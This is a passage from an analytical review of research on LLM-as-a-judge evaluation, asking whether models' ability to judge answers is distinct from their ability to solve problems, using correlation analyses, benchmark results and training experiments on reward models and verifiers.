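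The strength of the correlation between judging skill and general capability also depends on which judges the sample includes. A reward model (a model trained to score answers) built on Llama 3.1 8B reached 62.3 percent on JudgeBench, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B reached 40.9 percent as a judge. Part of the improvement comes from the format, because the reward model scores each answer separately and so can't contradict itself when the order of the answers changes. Even so, a sample with many reward models would probably show a weaker correlation.

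Specialized training doesn't always have this effect. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tested judges on reasoning about images and text. Small, recent general-purpose models outperformed several dedicated judges of similar size, and judging accuracy correlated strongly with general understanding of images and text. *S2J* (2025), which studies models that write out their judgments, found that models with similar problem-solving ability also had similar judging ability.

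### A small joint analysis

The 23 models in Liu and colleagues' published scores took enough tests for a very small joint analysis. Four of these tests suit the purpose:

- MixEval asks questions that resemble users' queries and have known answers.
- IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, which a program can check.
- HelpSteer3 tests whether a judge chooses the response that human annotators preferred.
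- AlignEval tests whether a judge chooses the response that GPT-4o preferred.

MixEval and IFEval are solving tests, and the other two are judging tests. No single model's taste sets the standard for both roles, and the solving tests use different questions from the judging tests. The scores give these correlations:

| | IFEval | HelpSteer3 | AlignEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval | 0.751 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
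| IFEval | | 0.766 | 0.770 |
| HelpSteer3 | | | 0.969 |

If solving and judging were a single ability, the three tetrad products would be equal, apart from sampling error. A separate judging factor would make the product of the correlation within solving and the correlation within judging the largest. That product is the largest, at 0.728, but the difference is small, since the two products of correlations between solving and judging are 0.674 and 0.630. These values imply a correlation of about 0.95 between solving ability and judging ability, or about 90 percent shared variance.

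With only 23 models, the differences between the products could easily be due to chance, so these data are compatible with a single ability. They are also compatible with a judging factor that matters more than the estimate suggests, because the result depends heavily on the weakest models. Without the eight lowest-ranked models in Chatbot Arena, the estimated correlation falls to about 0.75. Some decline is expected when the models are more alike in general ability, and 15 models are too few for a reliable figure. Still, someone choosing a judge would usually pick from the stronger models, where the correlation may be weaker.

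Both judging tests require a choice between two responses, so skill at that format may account for part of their correlation of 0.969. Both also measure agreement with preferences, so the result may not apply to verification, where the standard is correctness.

### Removing general capability

A simpler approach is to ask whether solving and judging still correlate after accounting for general capability. This is a partial correlation. Suppose that solving and judging correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.90 with a measure of general capability:

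partial correlation = (0.80 − 0.90 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.90²)) = −0.01 / 0.19 ≈ −0.05

General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.81 between solving and judging, slightly more than the observed 0.80. The observed correlation is therefore no evidence of a special connection between them, and the small negative correlation that remains after controlling for general capability is no evidence of a trade-off. If solving and judging had each correlated at only 0.80 with general capability, the partial correlation would have been 0.44.

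Judging could involve more than general capability even if the partial correlation between solving and judging is near zero. In this example, general capability explains 81 percent of the variance in judging scores. The other 19 percent could be luck or a judging ability that solving tests don't measure, and the partial correlation would be the same in either case.

A second judging test can help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose it also correlates at 0.90 with general capability. If the two judging tests correlate at 0.81 with each other, general capability explains everything they have in common. If they correlate at 0.90, their partial correlation controlling for general capability is 0.47, so they share something else as well.

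Even this comparison can mislead when general capability is measured imperfectly. In the scores from Liu and colleagues, the two judging tests still correlate at about 0.89 after controlling for two solving tests, MixEval and IFEval. This is not strong evidence of a separate judging ability, because a single ability behind all four tests would leave a partial correlation of about 0.84 in these data. The solving tests capture general capability incompletely, and whatever they miss remains in both judging scores. Factor analysis is better suited to the question because it allows for the unreliability of each test.

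### Judges that miss omissions

Some results seem to show that judging skill differs from general capability. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on 2,092 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was correct. The other contained a fabricated fact, a reversed logical relation or an overclaim, or omitted an essential condition, such as a case in which a drug is unsafe.

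Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on these pairs (97 percent) but the lowest accuracy on omissions (86 percent). GPT-4o-mini had the lowest overall accuracy (71 percent) but caught 95 percent of omissions. Across the seven judges, those that were better at spotting omissions tended to be worse at spotting fabricated facts (rank correlation −0.86).

This result is weaker evidence for a separate judging ability than it appears. Li and colleagues describe a group of closely related conditions as "general capability", but they measured all of them with judging tasks and gave the models no solving tests. The study therefore shows differences between kinds of judging, not between judging and solving. Four of the other measures had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.96 with each other: spotting fabricated facts, resisting padded answers, giving the same correct verdict in either order,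 and explaining verdicts well. This pattern would fit a general judging factor that doesn't include sensitivity to omissions.

The omission result is also less clear on harder pairs. Most judges scored above 90 percent on most of the original conditions, so the researchers used a separate set of 139 pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was again the best judge overall, with 76.3 percent. On the omission pairs, of which there were only 30, it scored 36.7 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 33.3 percent. The rank correlation between overall accuracy and omission accuracy was −0.33, which is indistinguishable from zero with seven judges.

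Five of the seven judges scored below 40 percent on these pairs, although guessing would give 50 percent. This may be because Gemini made the pairs harder by adding a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the flawed answer. A judge could detect the omission and still consider it less important than these changes, since judges only had to choose the better answer overall. If so, the scores partly measure how judges weigh the omission, as well as whether they detect it.

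### Small judges that outperform larger ones

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, compared 54 models with human graders on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Three people graded each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong. Some small models agreed with them more closely than much more capable models did:

| Judge | Correlation with human grades | Average kappa with each grader |
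|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.879 | 0.812 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.842 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.818 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.809 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.020 | 0.005 |

Han and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size. That seems reasonable for this task, but the task requires little of the ability that problem-solving tests measure. Every judge received a reference answer, so it only had to decide whether two texts agreed. Once a model can do that, further knowledge or reasoning ability may not help much.

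The ranking is also weak evidence that small models are better at recognizing correct answers without help, because it depends on human grades. The average kappa between graders was 0.801, so the best judges agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. A more capable model could lose points by being stricter than the graders about partly correct answers.

### Different judging tests rank judges differently

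If judging is a separate ability, a model that judges well on one test should also judge well on others. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench measures agreement with human preferences, JudgeBench measures recognition of correct answers, and the third measures whether a judge can tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 19th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 16th and 5th. Ten judges moved at least four places between some pair of benchmarks. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on every benchmark.

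Part of this instability arises because the judges scored close together on MT-Bench, where a small difference can move a judge many places. Their kappas spanned 13.5 points there, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench. The rest may reflect real differences between judging preferences and judging correctness. If so, a model could be good at one and mediocre at the other, and "judging ability" would name several skills, much as Guilford's evaluation tests did not share one ability.

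### Reliability is not judging skill

Researchers need to know how reliable a judging test is before they can interpret its correlation with a solving test. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that KR-20, a common measure of reliability, does not describe the judge. KR-20 measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-item checklists. Its verdicts on the 180 answers with usable output gave a KR-20 of 0.522, and the correct verdicts gave 0.523.

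A perfect judge would also have received a KR-20 of about 0.52, so that value is not evidence that the judge was unreliable. The statistic depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7 percent, changing the spread in answer quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The judge's errors can also raise or lower it, depending on how they cluster. Zhu notes that one earlier paper nevertheless treats a similar statistic below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the capability to judge.

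Suppose a solving test and a judging test correlate at 0.70 across models, and the solving test has a reliability of 0.90. Correcting for unreliable tests with 0.52 as the judging test's reliability would raise the correlation to 0.70 / √(0.90 × 0.52), or 1.02, which would wrongly suggest that judging and solving are identical. The correction requires a different kind of reliability, which measures how consistently the judging test ranks judges.

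### A battery that could settle the question

A good battery would measure each ability in more than one format, with objective answer keys throughout:

| | Choosing | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | Pick the right answer from several | Give the final answer or write a program |
| Judging | Accept or reject a proposed answer | Identify the first wrong step or faulty line |

Repeating these four tests in mathematics, programming and science would give 12 tests. A few tests of other capabilities would help to pin down the general factor. The useful evidence would be the correlations that remain after the analysis accounts for that factor:

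| Tests that remain correlated | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Judging mathematics and judging programming | A judging ability |
| Judging mathematics and solving mathematics | Knowledge of the subject |
| Choosing an answer and accepting or rejecting one | Skill at choosing |

Each test should use different questions, so that knowing a particular topic can't raise a model's score in both roles. The judging tests should not supply reference answers, and the errors they ask models to find should be hard enough to detect that the strongest models score differently.

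None of the models in the sample should have written the answers to be judged, because writing them can help or hurt a judge, depending on how the researchers construct the test. In *RankJudge* (2026), where judges compare pairs of conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd place when it generated the conversations, and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979. In JudgeBench, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3 percent of GPT-4o's answer pairs correctly but only 44.8 percent of its own, probably because its own pairs came from questions that it found difficult.

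The battery would also need many more models than most of these studies used. Suppose the combined solving and judging scores each have a reliability of 0.90. If the true correlation between the abilities is 0.90, about 60 models would be needed for the estimate to fall two standard errors below 1. If the true correlation is 0.95, as in the four-test analysis, about 145 would be needed. Both figures apply to independent models, so a sample with many closely related models or very different model sizes would need further controls.

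Public data are not yet sufficient for a joint analysis of judging and solving, which needs the same models throughout. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* collects individual responses from 270 benchmarks, a few of which test grading or judging. S-GRADES, which tests grading of student answers, has 77 entries. RefGrader, which tests grading of Olympiad proofs with reference solutions, has 31. SketchJudge, which tests grading of hand-drawn answers, has 38, from only 16 models under different settings. MathArena, which tests solving, has 104. These totals don't show how many models took both kinds of test.

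Stanford AIMS Lab's collections built specifically for judging have other gaps. The *JudgeBench* data cover 19 judges and 350 items but contain only 2,897 responses, while a complete table would need at least 6,650. *JudgeTuning LMSys human agreement* has 3,000 comparisons but only seven judges. *RewardBench 2* is much larger, with 188 entries and 1,824 items, but it tests reward models, many of which only assign scores and so can't take the solving tests.

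The quickest way to fill the gap would probably be to give at least three judging tests to the 156 models that Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed, which already have scores on ten varied benchmarks. The results would show whether the judging tests load only on the general factor or also have something in common beyond it.

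## Solving and judging the same question

The high correlations between solving and judging, such as those Chen and colleagues report, compare the average scores of different models. They don't show whether a model judges best on the questions it can solve, as we would expect if judging mostly means solving the question again.

### How averages can agree when questions do not

Suppose a model tries 100 questions and also judges one proposed answer to each. It solves 60 of them and gives 80 correct verdicts. Two very different patterns produce these totals:

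| | Linked: judged correctly | Linked: misjudged | Unlinked: judged correctly | Unlinked: misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (60) | 60 | 0 | 48 | 12 |
| Not solved (40) | 20 | 20 | 32 | 8 |

In the linked pattern, the model judges perfectly when it can solve the question and guesses when it can't. In the unlinked pattern, it judges 80 percent of answers correctly whether or not it can solve the question. If each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, the correlation between solving and judging across questions is 0.61 in the linked pattern and 0 in the unlinked one.

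A comparison between models can't distinguish these patterns because it uses only each model's totals. In case 1 of the earlier four-model example, the correlation across models is 1 whichever pattern the models follow. Larger size or better training could raise both totals without connecting solving and judging on any given question.

The linked correlation is only 0.61, even though all of the model's judging skill comes from solving, because half of its guesses are right. A moderate correlation across questions can therefore reflect a very close connection between solving and judging.

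### The early studies

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models can produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it. They compared how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people could write a response and then pick the right one from several, using 13 language datasets. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing and worse at picking. When the wrong options for a summarization task were subtle, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 100 percent to 19 percent, while people's accuracy stayed high.

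This claim compares the models' level of performance with people's. It also depends on how the researchers scored the two tasks. Any written response that human raters found acceptable counted as correct, but only one option was correct in the picking task. In another experiment, the models often failed to answer simple questions about text they had just written. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that people would answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

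Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, moved closer to single questions. Three models answered 905 trivia questions and judged other models' answers to them. GPT-4 answered 88 percent correctly and judged 80 percent correctly, GPT-3.5 scored 79 and 62 percent, and PaLM-2, a Google model, scored 66 and 70 percent. The counts that Oh and colleagues published also show how often each judge accepted a right answer, depending on whether it had answered the question correctly itself:

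| Judge | Right answers accepted, question solved | Right answers accepted, question not solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86 percent | 73 percent |
| GPT-4 | 79 percent | 78 percent |
| PaLM-2 | 91 percent | 89 percent |

For GPT-4 and PaLM-2, having solved a question made almost no difference to how well they judged answers to it. PaLM-2's result is easy to explain because it accepted most answers, including 84 percent of the wrong ones on questions it had solved. GPT-4's result is more interesting because it accepted only 20 percent of the wrong answers on questions it had solved. However, its figure for unsolved questions comes from just 45 answers, and the study doesn't report what share of the wrong ones it accepted.

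In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a form of self-improvement in which a model writes many answers, judges them, and trains on the ones it approves. Their generation-verification gap is how much better the approved answers are, on average, than all the answers. For example, if 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and it approves 30 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, 67 percent of the approved answers are right, and the gap is 27 points. *Mind the Gap* found almost no gap on factual questions, and only the largest models had one on Sudoku puzzles. The gap did not increase with the accuracy of the original answers.

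A later study, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), found that training on self-approved answers mainly makes models more confident in solutions they could already reach. Models had trouble distinguishing correct reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning, and the largest gains came from a final round of training with correct labels. Researchers have also stopped expecting the gap between solving and judging to go in one direction. Sieker and Zarrieß, in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, found a large difference in many models between how well they use language that suits its context and how well they judge it. Newer experiments also control for whether the judged answer is right, which the early ones mostly did not.

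### Holding the judged answer fixed

A judge's verdicts can be more accurate on questions it can solve even if it doesn't use its own solutions. Suppose a judge accepts every answer without reading it. The questions it can solve are probably easier for other models too, so 90 percent of the answers it sees to those questions might be right, compared with 40 percent for the other questions. Its verdicts will be correct at those same rates. If it can solve 60 percent of the questions, solving and judging will correlate at 0.53 across questions.

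*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that real judges behave somewhat like this. The study tested 11 judges from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families on answers by three mostly weaker models. On MMLU Pro exam questions, the share of answers that judges called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. As judges, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60 percent on questions that they had solved and the answering model had not.

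To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated the partial correlation between solving and judging across questions, controlling for whether the judged answer was right. They reported it for 11 judges on three benchmarks. It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases and never reached 0.5. They then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, and the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average:

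| Benchmark | Ordinary judging | With the judge's own answer as reference |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU Pro | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| MT-Bench Writing | 0.28 | 0.79 |

Lin and colleagues' conclusion that judging ability is largely independent of generation ability seems too strong. Suppose a judge solves 60 percent of the questions and evaluates each answer only by comparing it with its own. If half of the answers it sees are right, and its own wrong answers match the wrong answers it sees a fifth of the time, the partial correlation will be about 0.74. The observed 0.23 on MMLU Pro is well below this but clearly above zero, and it should be compared with 0.74 or with the 0.53 that judges reached when they could see their own answers.

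The GSM8K figures deserve less weight. Each judge answered only 100 GSM8K questions, and the strongest judges solved nearly all of them, so their correlations depend on very few failures. Lin and colleagues left GSM8K out of a more detailed breakdown for this reason, but the dataset still accounts for 11 of the 33 cases.

The 0.35 rise in correlation is also partly built into the method. A judge that compares answers with its own will be right when its own answer is right and often wrong when it isn't, so the correlation must increase even if the verdicts don't improve. On MMLU Pro, the method improved judging only for models that solved more than half of the questions. The experiment does show that judges weren't already making this comparison consistently, because otherwise giving them their own answers would have changed little.

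### Four ways to reach a verdict

A judge might solve the question again and compare answers, recognize a right answer that it could not have produced, rely on something other than what it knows, or favor answers that resemble its own. These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | If the judge can solve the question | If it can't solve it and sees a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Re-solving | Its verdict is nearly always correct | It usually rejects the answer |
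| Recognition | Its verdict is usually correct | It often accepts the answer |
| Unused knowledge | It is often wrong, but improves if it has to solve the question first | It depends on what the judge relies on instead |
| Preference for its own answers | It accepts answers that resemble its own | It usually rejects the answer |

The same judge could use different methods on different questions, so evidence for one explanation doesn't rule out the others.

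### Judging by solving again

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) states the re-solving explanation most directly. A judge without a reference answer can rely only on its own ability to solve the question, so it must be able to produce an answer to grade one. The paper limits this explanation to questions with a single right answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence.

*S2J* provides good evidence that judges are limited by whether they know the correct answer. When the prompt included that answer, models of quite different ability all judged with about 95 percent accuracy. Comparing two answers against a known solution is evidently easy, and most of the difference between judges comes from whether they have that solution.

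But this doesn't show that judges ordinarily try to solve the question. The trivia results suggest that they often don't. The three judges accepted 73 to 89 percent of right answers to questions they had got wrong, and a judge that compared answers with its own would have rejected most of these. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* describes a similar case, in which a tutor based on GPT-4 failed to solve a problem but correctly judged that a worked solution had no errors, pointing out that it applied the identity for a sum of cubes properly. The paper takes this as a sign that critique draws on partly different capabilities from solving. The example fits that reading, since following someone else's use of an identity is easier than thinking to use it. However, the solution was correct, so a judge that rarely reports errors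 would have given the same verdict.

When the task is to find the first wrong step, the same paper reports a much stronger link between solving and judging than Lin and colleagues found. The difference in tasks may explain part of this. A judge can often guess a yes-or-no verdict correctly, which weakens the correlation with solving, but it is less likely to guess the first wrong step. Finding that step may also require the judge to work through the problem.

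When judges don't solve the problem again, they may rely on style. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested eight models as judges of mathematical reasoning and could predict 70 percent of their decisions from simple features of the language, such as sequences of parts of speech. This does not prove that the judges used those features, because right and wrong answers may also differ in style. The judges also tended to choose the answer from the generally better model even when that answer was wrong, which is harder to explain if they solved the problems again.

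### Knowledge that judges do not use

A model that can solve a problem but misjudges an answer to it probably had the relevant knowledge and failed to apply it. The S2J paper reports such misjudgments on 14 to 37 percent of solved problems, depending on the model. It attributes them to a drop in solving performance when models judge. A model that solves a problem when asked to solve it may solve it incorrectly, or not at all, when asked to compare two answers.

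In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved this correctly. As a judge, it approved an answer in which the x-coordinate was halved to get (2, 2) and a sum of 4, and criticized the one with the correct point, (8, 2).

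The percentages somewhat overstate how much knowledge goes unused, because models solve some problems by luck. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 20 percent of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will answer about 40 percent correctly, half of them by luck. If it then judges perfectly on the questions it can work out and at chance on the others, it will misjudge about a quarter of the problems it solved. Luck probably has the largest effect on GPQA, which has four-option questions. Qwen2.5-7B misjudged 44.5 percent of the problems it had solved there, and it still misjudged 33.7 percent on competition mathematics, where lucky answers are much rarer.

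Training can reduce the problem. The S2J method requires the model to solve the problem before judging, and gives it half a point for a correct solution and half a point for a correct verdict. For questions without a single right answer, another model's scores replace the check on the solution. The researchers also tried each reward separately:

| Reward in training | Judging accuracy | Solved problems misjudged |
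|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 percent | 37.3 percent |
| Correct solution only | 53.4 percent | 44.5 percent |
| Correct verdict only | 62.5 percent | 30.4 percent |
| Both | 65.5 percent | 21.1 percent |

When both were rewarded, misjudgments of problems the model had solved fell by 16.2 points, more than twice as much as when only verdicts were rewarded. This supports the unused-knowledge explanation, since the extra reward encouraged the model to work out the answer while judging. Overall judging errors fell by only 8.8 points, though on a somewhat broader set of tasks, which suggests that the model improved mainly on problems it could already solve.

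Reading comprehension offers a cleaner test because the passage contains everything the model needs. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, had two models answer questions about a passage and then judge their own answers. Answering accuracy was higher than self-evaluation accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

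A model that accepts all its own answers is as accurate at judging as it is at answering. If Bandyopadhyay's scores are plain accuracies, then on three benchmarks the models judged worse than they would have by accepting everything. That is a real failure, but it is easier to avoid when questions are harder. A model that answers 90 percent of questions correctly must misjudge fewer than 10 percent of its answers to do better than accepting them all, while one that answers 40 percent correctly could score 60 percent by rejecting them all. MuSiQue may therefore be an exception because it is difficult, not because judging works differently there.

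Bandyopadhyay's attention analysis is more informative about the cause. Attention weights describe how strongly a model draws on each earlier part of the text when producing the next word. The models gave three to five times less attention to the passage when judging than when answering, and they gave very little to the proposed answer. A judge can hardly solve a reading question again without using the passage, so this is evidence against the idea that the models judge by solving the question again. But attention weights are only a rough guide to what information a model uses, and the analysis covered only two models.

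An experiment with newer models changes the available information directly. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to find citations of internet standards documents that newer documents had replaced. Judges could do this from the texts alone. In another condition they also had a record of replacements, from which the researchers had removed the relevant entries:

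| Judge | Faults found from the texts alone | Faults found with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nearly every fault when a record made the work seem unnecessary, although it was able to find nearly all of them. The judges could detect these faults, but they relied on an easier source and mostly reported no problem. This experiment did not measure solving, but it shows that strong recent models can also fail to use evidence they can interpret.

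Judges may also have information that they don't use in their verdicts. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models. The classifiers judged answers accurately, even though the models' own generated judgments were poor. This is weaker evidence for unused knowledge, because the classifiers learned from labeled examples and may have found information that the models represent but cannot use for a verdict.

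### Recognizing an answer

The best evidence for recognition comes from factual questions. A model can't derive the score of an old basketball game by reasoning, so it needs some memory of it. Davidson and colleagues taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each fact had ten differently worded training sentences. Training never included the questions they later used to test recall and recognition.

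All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a time, they could reliably say whether a proposed cure was the right one but could almost never name the right one themselves. With further training, most became as good at producing the facts as at verifying them. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original facts collapsed quickly, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher accuracy.

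They also replaced some of the facts with new versions. The models soon stopped producing the old answers, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the old and the new. Large commercial models have a milder version of this problem. When judging whether a song held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 rejected a random top-ten song more often than one that had held that position a week earlier or later.

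GPT 5.4 seems to have recognized some basketball scores from about 2013 that it could not produce. It produced the right score 50 percent of the time, accepted the right score 80 percent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 percent of the time, so its verdicts were correct 84 percent of the time on average. If it had judged by re-solving the question and comparing scores, it would have accepted the right score only about half the time. If it had also guessed whenever it couldn't recall the score, its verdicts would have been correct 75 percent of the time.

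Partial memory could account for this. A model that has memorized who won, or that the game was close, can reject many wrong scores even if it hasn't memorized the right one. This is still recognition, and it helps a judge, but it requires less information than producing the exact score. Longer reasoning did not meaningfully improve either production or overall verification, as one would expect if memory is the limit.

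The source of the answers probably explains why these results differ from the near-zero factual gap that Song and colleagues found. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, and a model that misremembers a fact will often accept the same mistake when judging. Davidson and colleagues supplied answers from outside, so the right answer could appear even when the model would never have produced it.

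A model may also recognize a better response to an open-ended request when it has not produced one itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared responses that a smaller model wrote with and without users' feedback. A larger model preferred the response written with feedback 87.7 percent of the time on requests where it could improve its own response without feedback, and 72.2 percent of the time on requests where it needed feedback to do so. The 15.5-point drop links judging to producing, but 72.2 percent is still well above chance, so the judge could often recognize an improvement on requests where it had not found one itself. The comparison assumes that responses written with feedback are better, and they may also differ in length or style.

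### Favoring one's own answers

Models often prefer their own answers even when these are wrong. A model that judges answers by solving the question again would show the same pattern without any favoritism, because when it repeats its original mistake, its new answer matches its old one. On questions with a single right answer, it is therefore hard to tell whether a judge favors its own work or just repeats its mistakes.

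The distinction is easier to draw in creative writing because there is no solution to repeat. *CSWBench* (2026) had models write and evaluate stories and other texts that switch between languages. After adjustment, GPT-5.6-Sol scored its own texts 0.45 points higher than texts by other developers' models, and texts by two related GPT models 0.52 points higher. The difference between the two figures was well within what chance could produce. This suggests that the model favors a style it shares with related models, rather than its own work in particular.

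The preference also doesn't always appear. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found none when models judged short answers taken directly from a passage, where style has little room to vary. In the trivia study, GPT-4 failed to approve 7.7 percent of its own correct answers and GPT-3.5 failed to approve 18 percent, mostly by answering "I don't know". The preference can't easily explain the weak correlations that Lin and colleagues found, because their judges assessed answers by other models. A general tendency to accept answers fits those results better.

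### Whether the results require a distinct ability

Judging an answer by re-solving the question doesn't require a separate evaluation ability, since it depends on solving and on a comparison that even weak models can make. Recognizing a correct answer seems more likely to require one. Davidson and colleagues conclude that factual verification and generation should count as distinct capabilities because they develop differently during training.

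However, a single memory would produce all three of their results if recognizing an answer had a lower threshold than producing it. Suppose each possible answer has a memory strength, and a model accepts any answer with a strength above 5 but produces the strongest answer only if its strength is above 8. As a fact's strength rises from 0 to 9, the model can recognize it before it can produce it. If unrelated training then lowers the strength to 6, the model can no longer produce the fact but still recognizes it. And if an update leaves the old answer at 6 and raises the new one to 9, the model produces only the new answer but accepts both.

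The unused-knowledge explanation doesn't require a separate store of knowledge either, but it could still make judging separable across models. Some models may routinely work out an answer before giving a verdict, while others judge by style or accept whatever looks reasonable. A judging factor could then reflect a habit of checking, even if every model used the same knowledge to solve and to judge.

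Training results are the hardest to reconcile with a single ability. In the S2J experiment, rewarding only correct solutions made the model worse at judging, even though it produced those solutions while acting as a judge. In Bandyopadhyay's experiment, further training on answering made models accept too many answers, and further training on evaluation made them worse at answering. If the two roles drew on one skill in the same way, practice at either should have helped both. But training on one kind of output can disrupt how a model produces another without changing its knowledge, and a model that starts accepting too many answers may only have lowered its threshold for accepting them.

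## Whether judging can be trained apart from solving

Solving and judging may correlate across models only because developers improve both. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model on judging alone and measuring both skills before and after. If solving also improves, the judge training must have caused the improvement.

### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they study brain injuries. If an injury impairs a patient's speech but not their comprehension, they call it a single dissociation. This suggests that speech and comprehension depend on different parts of the brain, but speaking may simply be harder, so that any injury affects it first. In a double dissociation, another patient's injury impairs comprehension but not speech, and a difference in difficulty can't explain both cases.

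For language models, a double dissociation would mean that training on judging improves judging but not solving, while training on solving improves solving but not judging. The invented figures below, in percentage points, show why both halves matter:

| Training | One ability: solving | One ability: judging | Two abilities: solving | Two abilities: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On judging | +2 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
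| On solving | +2 | +10 | +10 | 0 |

In the one-ability case, the judging test is five times as sensitive to improvement as the solving test. Someone who ran only the judge training would see judging rise by 10 points and solving by 2, and might conclude that the skills are nearly separate. Training on solving would reveal the mistake, because judging would again rise by 10 points.

Even a double dissociation could result from the test format. A model may learn to give verdicts in the format a benchmark requires without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A convincing improvement in judging should therefore hold when the format changes and carry over to new subjects, new questions, and answers from new models.

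### How developers train judges

A reward model reads a question and an answer and returns a number, without writing anything. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one. The difference between the two scores gives the predicted probability that answer A is the better one:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores of 3 and 1, for example, give a probability of 0.88. Training raises this probability for the answers that people actually preferred.

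A verifier estimates whether an answer is correct. Trained verifiers go back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family. They sampled many solutions to each training problem, labeled each one by whether its final answer was right, and trained a verifier to predict the label. On a new problem, the system sampled many solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. *V-STaR* (2024), which builds on this method, explains that the verifier was also trained to predict the text of the solutions. So even this early verifier was trained on something close to solving, although some of the solutions were wrong.

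A generative judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers can train it to imitate judgments that reached the right verdict (supervised fine-tuning), train it to prefer those judgments over ones that reached the wrong verdict (direct preference optimization, or DPO), or reward it when its own verdict is right (reinforcement learning). Many recent verifiers are generative judges.

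Generative judges are better than reward models for testing whether judging can be trained apart from solving, because researchers can also test them on solving problems. But generative judges can solve a problem while judging an answer to it, so training them to judge may include practice at solving.

### Better judging with the same solving

*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of judging improving separately from solving. The paper used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to compare two solutions and rate each from 0 to 10. A rating v is treated as a probability of 0.1 + 0.08v that the solution is right, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A rating of 10 earns −0.11 if the solution is right and −2.30 if it is wrong, while a rating of 5 earns −0.69 either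 way. The judge does best on average by reporting its true confidence, so if it is 70 percent sure a solution is right, it should give 7.5.

Before training, the model rated almost every solution highly. Afterwards, it could often recognize when both solutions were wrong, and the gap between its ratings of right and wrong solutions had widened. Lowering every rating by the same amount would not have widened the gap, so the model seems to have become better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

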